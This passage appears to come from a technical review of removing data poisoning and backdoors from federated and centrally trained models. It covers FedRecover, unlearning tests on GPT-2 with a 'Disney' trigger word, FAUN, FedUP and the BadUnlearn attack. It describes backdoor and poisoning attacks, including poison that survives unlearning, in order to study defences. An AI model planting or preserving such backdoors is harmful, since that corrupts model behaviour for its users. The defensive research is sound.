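FedRecover saves the clients more work by having the server estimate most of their updates. The server must store the global model and every client's update from every round. After identifying the malicious clients, it restarts from the initial model and simulates training without them.

1. For the first 20 rounds, the remaining clients compute their updates as usual.
2. After that, the server estimates each client's update from the one it stored for the same round of the original training.
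3. In every tenth round, all clients compute exact updates, which limits the build-up of errors. A client also does so whenever its estimated update has an unusually large entry.
4. In the last five rounds, the clients again compute all updates themselves.

The estimate in step 2 comes from the way a gradient changes between two models:

$$\hat g = \bar g + H(\hat w - \bar w).$$

Here $\bar g$ is the client's stored gradient at the old model $\bar w$, $\hat w$ is the rebuilt model, and $H$ is the curvature of the client's loss. The server approximates the effect of $H$ from the most recent exact updates. Suppose an honest client in the running example had a gradient of 0.9 when the old model was at 2.9, and the rebuilt model is at 1.9. With a curvature of 1, the estimate is $0.9 + (1.9-2.9) = -0.1$, which is exactly the gradient the client would have computed.

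For strongly convex losses, Cao and colleagues prove that the rebuilt model stays close to the retrained one. If every estimated gradient is wrong by at most $M$, the two end up no further apart than

$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}} \le \frac{2M}{\mu}.$$

For a fixed $M$, a smaller step size therefore doesn't close the gap. Cao and colleagues assume without proof that $M$ is finite, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for neural networks.

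In experiments on four datasets, FedRecover performed nearly as well as retraining. In one MNIST test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, with a 7% error rate on ordinary images. The remaining clients did 88% less work with FedRecover than with retraining. When the server used only stored updates and never contacted the clients, the model was hardly better than random guessing.

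The 88% saving is relative to retraining with one small batch per client per round. If each client processes 50 batches per round, retraining needs 35% less communication than FedRecover, but more than 30 times as much computation. For phones on slow connections, retraining with more local steps could be the better choice.

FedRecover needed up to 200 gigabytes of storage in these tests. Cao and colleagues estimate that it would need about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, even with a small image model. Both FedRecover and FedEraser also require each client's individual update, which secure aggregation would hide from the server.

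The two methods erase whole clients, so they can reuse the stored updates of the honest clients, whose data have not changed. If every client instead deletes a bad tenth of its samples, every stored update was computed from contaminated data, and FedRecover's guarantee no longer applies. When errors are scattered across clients, the remaining options are therefore to retrain or to continue training on the cleaned data.

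### Poison that survives unlearning

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested continued training on clean data and seven other unlearning methods, all on data held in one place. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training samples, trained a model, and gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the original training computation. The models were an image classifier for CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2, which they fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

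One attack was designed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten more passes over the data. SCRUB trains a new copy of the model to match the old model's outputs on clean samples and to differ from them on poisoned ones.

| Method | 1.5% poisoned | 2% poisoned | 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, no remedy | 81.7 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Continued clean training | 87.7 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
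| SCRUB | 85.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| Continued training of the last three layers | 71.2 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| Retraining of the last three layers only | 49.9 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| Full retraining | 89.2 | 89.2 | 89.2 |

Continuing to train on clean data recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy, which is more than the paper's title suggests. The two methods that changed only the last layers made the model worse. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the poisoned samples, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

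Other kinds of poison were harder to remove. Some attacks made the model misclassify one chosen image, or any review that contained the word "Disney". Further training on clean data preserved ordinary accuracy but had little or no effect on these errors, and no method removed them while keeping the model as accurate as a retrained one.

A third test added faint random noise to some training images. The noise hardly affects accuracy, but anyone who knows it can look for its trace in the model's gradients. At a false alarm rate of 1%, this check identified 2.8% of the poisoned images both before unlearning and after continued training on clean data. Adding noise to the training steps lowered the figure to 1.5%, while complete removal would lower it to 1%. Most of the methods had looked successful under a standard membership inference test. This weakens the evidence for FedEraser, which relied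 on such a test.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned samples move the model further than the same number of random clean samples, so moving it back takes more steps than the budget allows. The poison also moves the model in directions in which clean samples have almost no gradient, as in the example with $x_2$. They support both with experiments on linear models, so the explanations may be incomplete for deep networks.

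### What carries over to federated training

The difficulty with flat directions also arises in federated learning, because honest clients that continue with FedAvg minimise the same kind of clean objective. Averaging their updates cannot produce a gradient along a direction in which none of their samples has one.

FedEraser and FedRecover avoid this problem by returning to the initial model. Methods that start from the contaminated model are more exposed to it. *Federated Unlearning* (2022), which shares its main title with Liu and colleagues' separate paper, proposes one such method. The client to be erased first trains the model to raise the loss on its own data, keeping it within a fixed distance of a reference model built from the other clients' models. The other clients then train it for a few more rounds. A hospital that has discovered its own mistake could carry out the first step,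 but an attacker has no reason to cooperate.

Ordinary labelling errors are probably easier to undo than the poisons in these tests. The attack on overall accuracy took about a week to compute and allowed changes of any size to the images, which Pawelczyk and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. If a client mislabels some cardigans as jackets, other clients' correctly labelled cardigans push the model back towards the right answer.

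### Tests with poisoned clients

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods with full retraining. Its own method, FAUN, starts from the contaminated model. The server averages each malicious client's last ten updates, then uses a small clean dataset to make each average as harmful as possible. The server subtracts this estimate of the attack from the model in the first ten recovery rounds, while the honest clients continue training. The honest clients then train normally for another 40 rounds.

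In the main test, six of 20 clients were malicious, and the honest clients had similar MNIST data. The malicious clients altered their updates to reduce accuracy in one attack and planted a backdoor in the other. Crab is a faster variant of FedEraser.

| Method | Accuracy after altered updates (%) | Accuracy after backdoor (%) | Backdoor success (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 70.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 | – |
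| FedRecover | 92.7 | 90.4 | 0.5 | 744–790 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 91.8 | 1.1 | 490 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 93.7 | 0.8 | 338–376 |
| FAUN | 96.3 | 97.3 | 0.5 | 124 |
| Full retraining | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 |

All four methods nearly eliminate the backdoor, but FedRecover and FedEraser take longer than retraining and give a less accurate model. FedRecover reduces the clients' work by adding work for the server, so its total time can easily be higher. FedEraser ran for as many rounds as the original training, which may explain why its earlier fourfold speed-up disappeared. On CIFAR-10 with altered updates, FAUN raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2%, while retraining reached 84.5%.

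The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, in which honest clients continue training from the contaminated model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the recovery of accuracy mainly to the ordinary training rounds. The subtraction seems to matter more for removing the backdoor, whose success rate fell below 10% after only two rounds of subtraction.

Unlike the previous study, *FedUP* (2025) tested plain label errors, using clients with flipped labels on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Its method prunes some of the model's weights and then trains the model further. Test accuracy recovered almost completely in nearly all cases, and in fewer rounds than retraining. Recovery was harder when clients' data differed, because their contributions to the model overlapped more. Accuracy on the malicious clients' data also fell, as it should if their labels are wrong, but general damage to the model would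 also lower it.

*Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) uses a milder case, with one label-flipping client among 64. In the running example, one client out of 64 with entirely bad data would shift the minimum by only 0.16 and add 0.012 to the loss, if all clients count equally. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of removal in this case, because there is little damage to repair. The study also counts the resources used in the original training, because some unlearning methods change that training and use extra resources there, which measuring only the removal step would miss.

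Attackers that the server missed can also attack again during recovery. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with undetected malicious clients that repeated essentially the same attacks as before. It still matched retraining when detection missed up to half of the malicious clients, except under plain averaging, where it no longer did so once detection missed 40% or more. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) introduces BadUnlearn, an attack on the recovery process, and tests it with a fifth of the remaining clients malicious.
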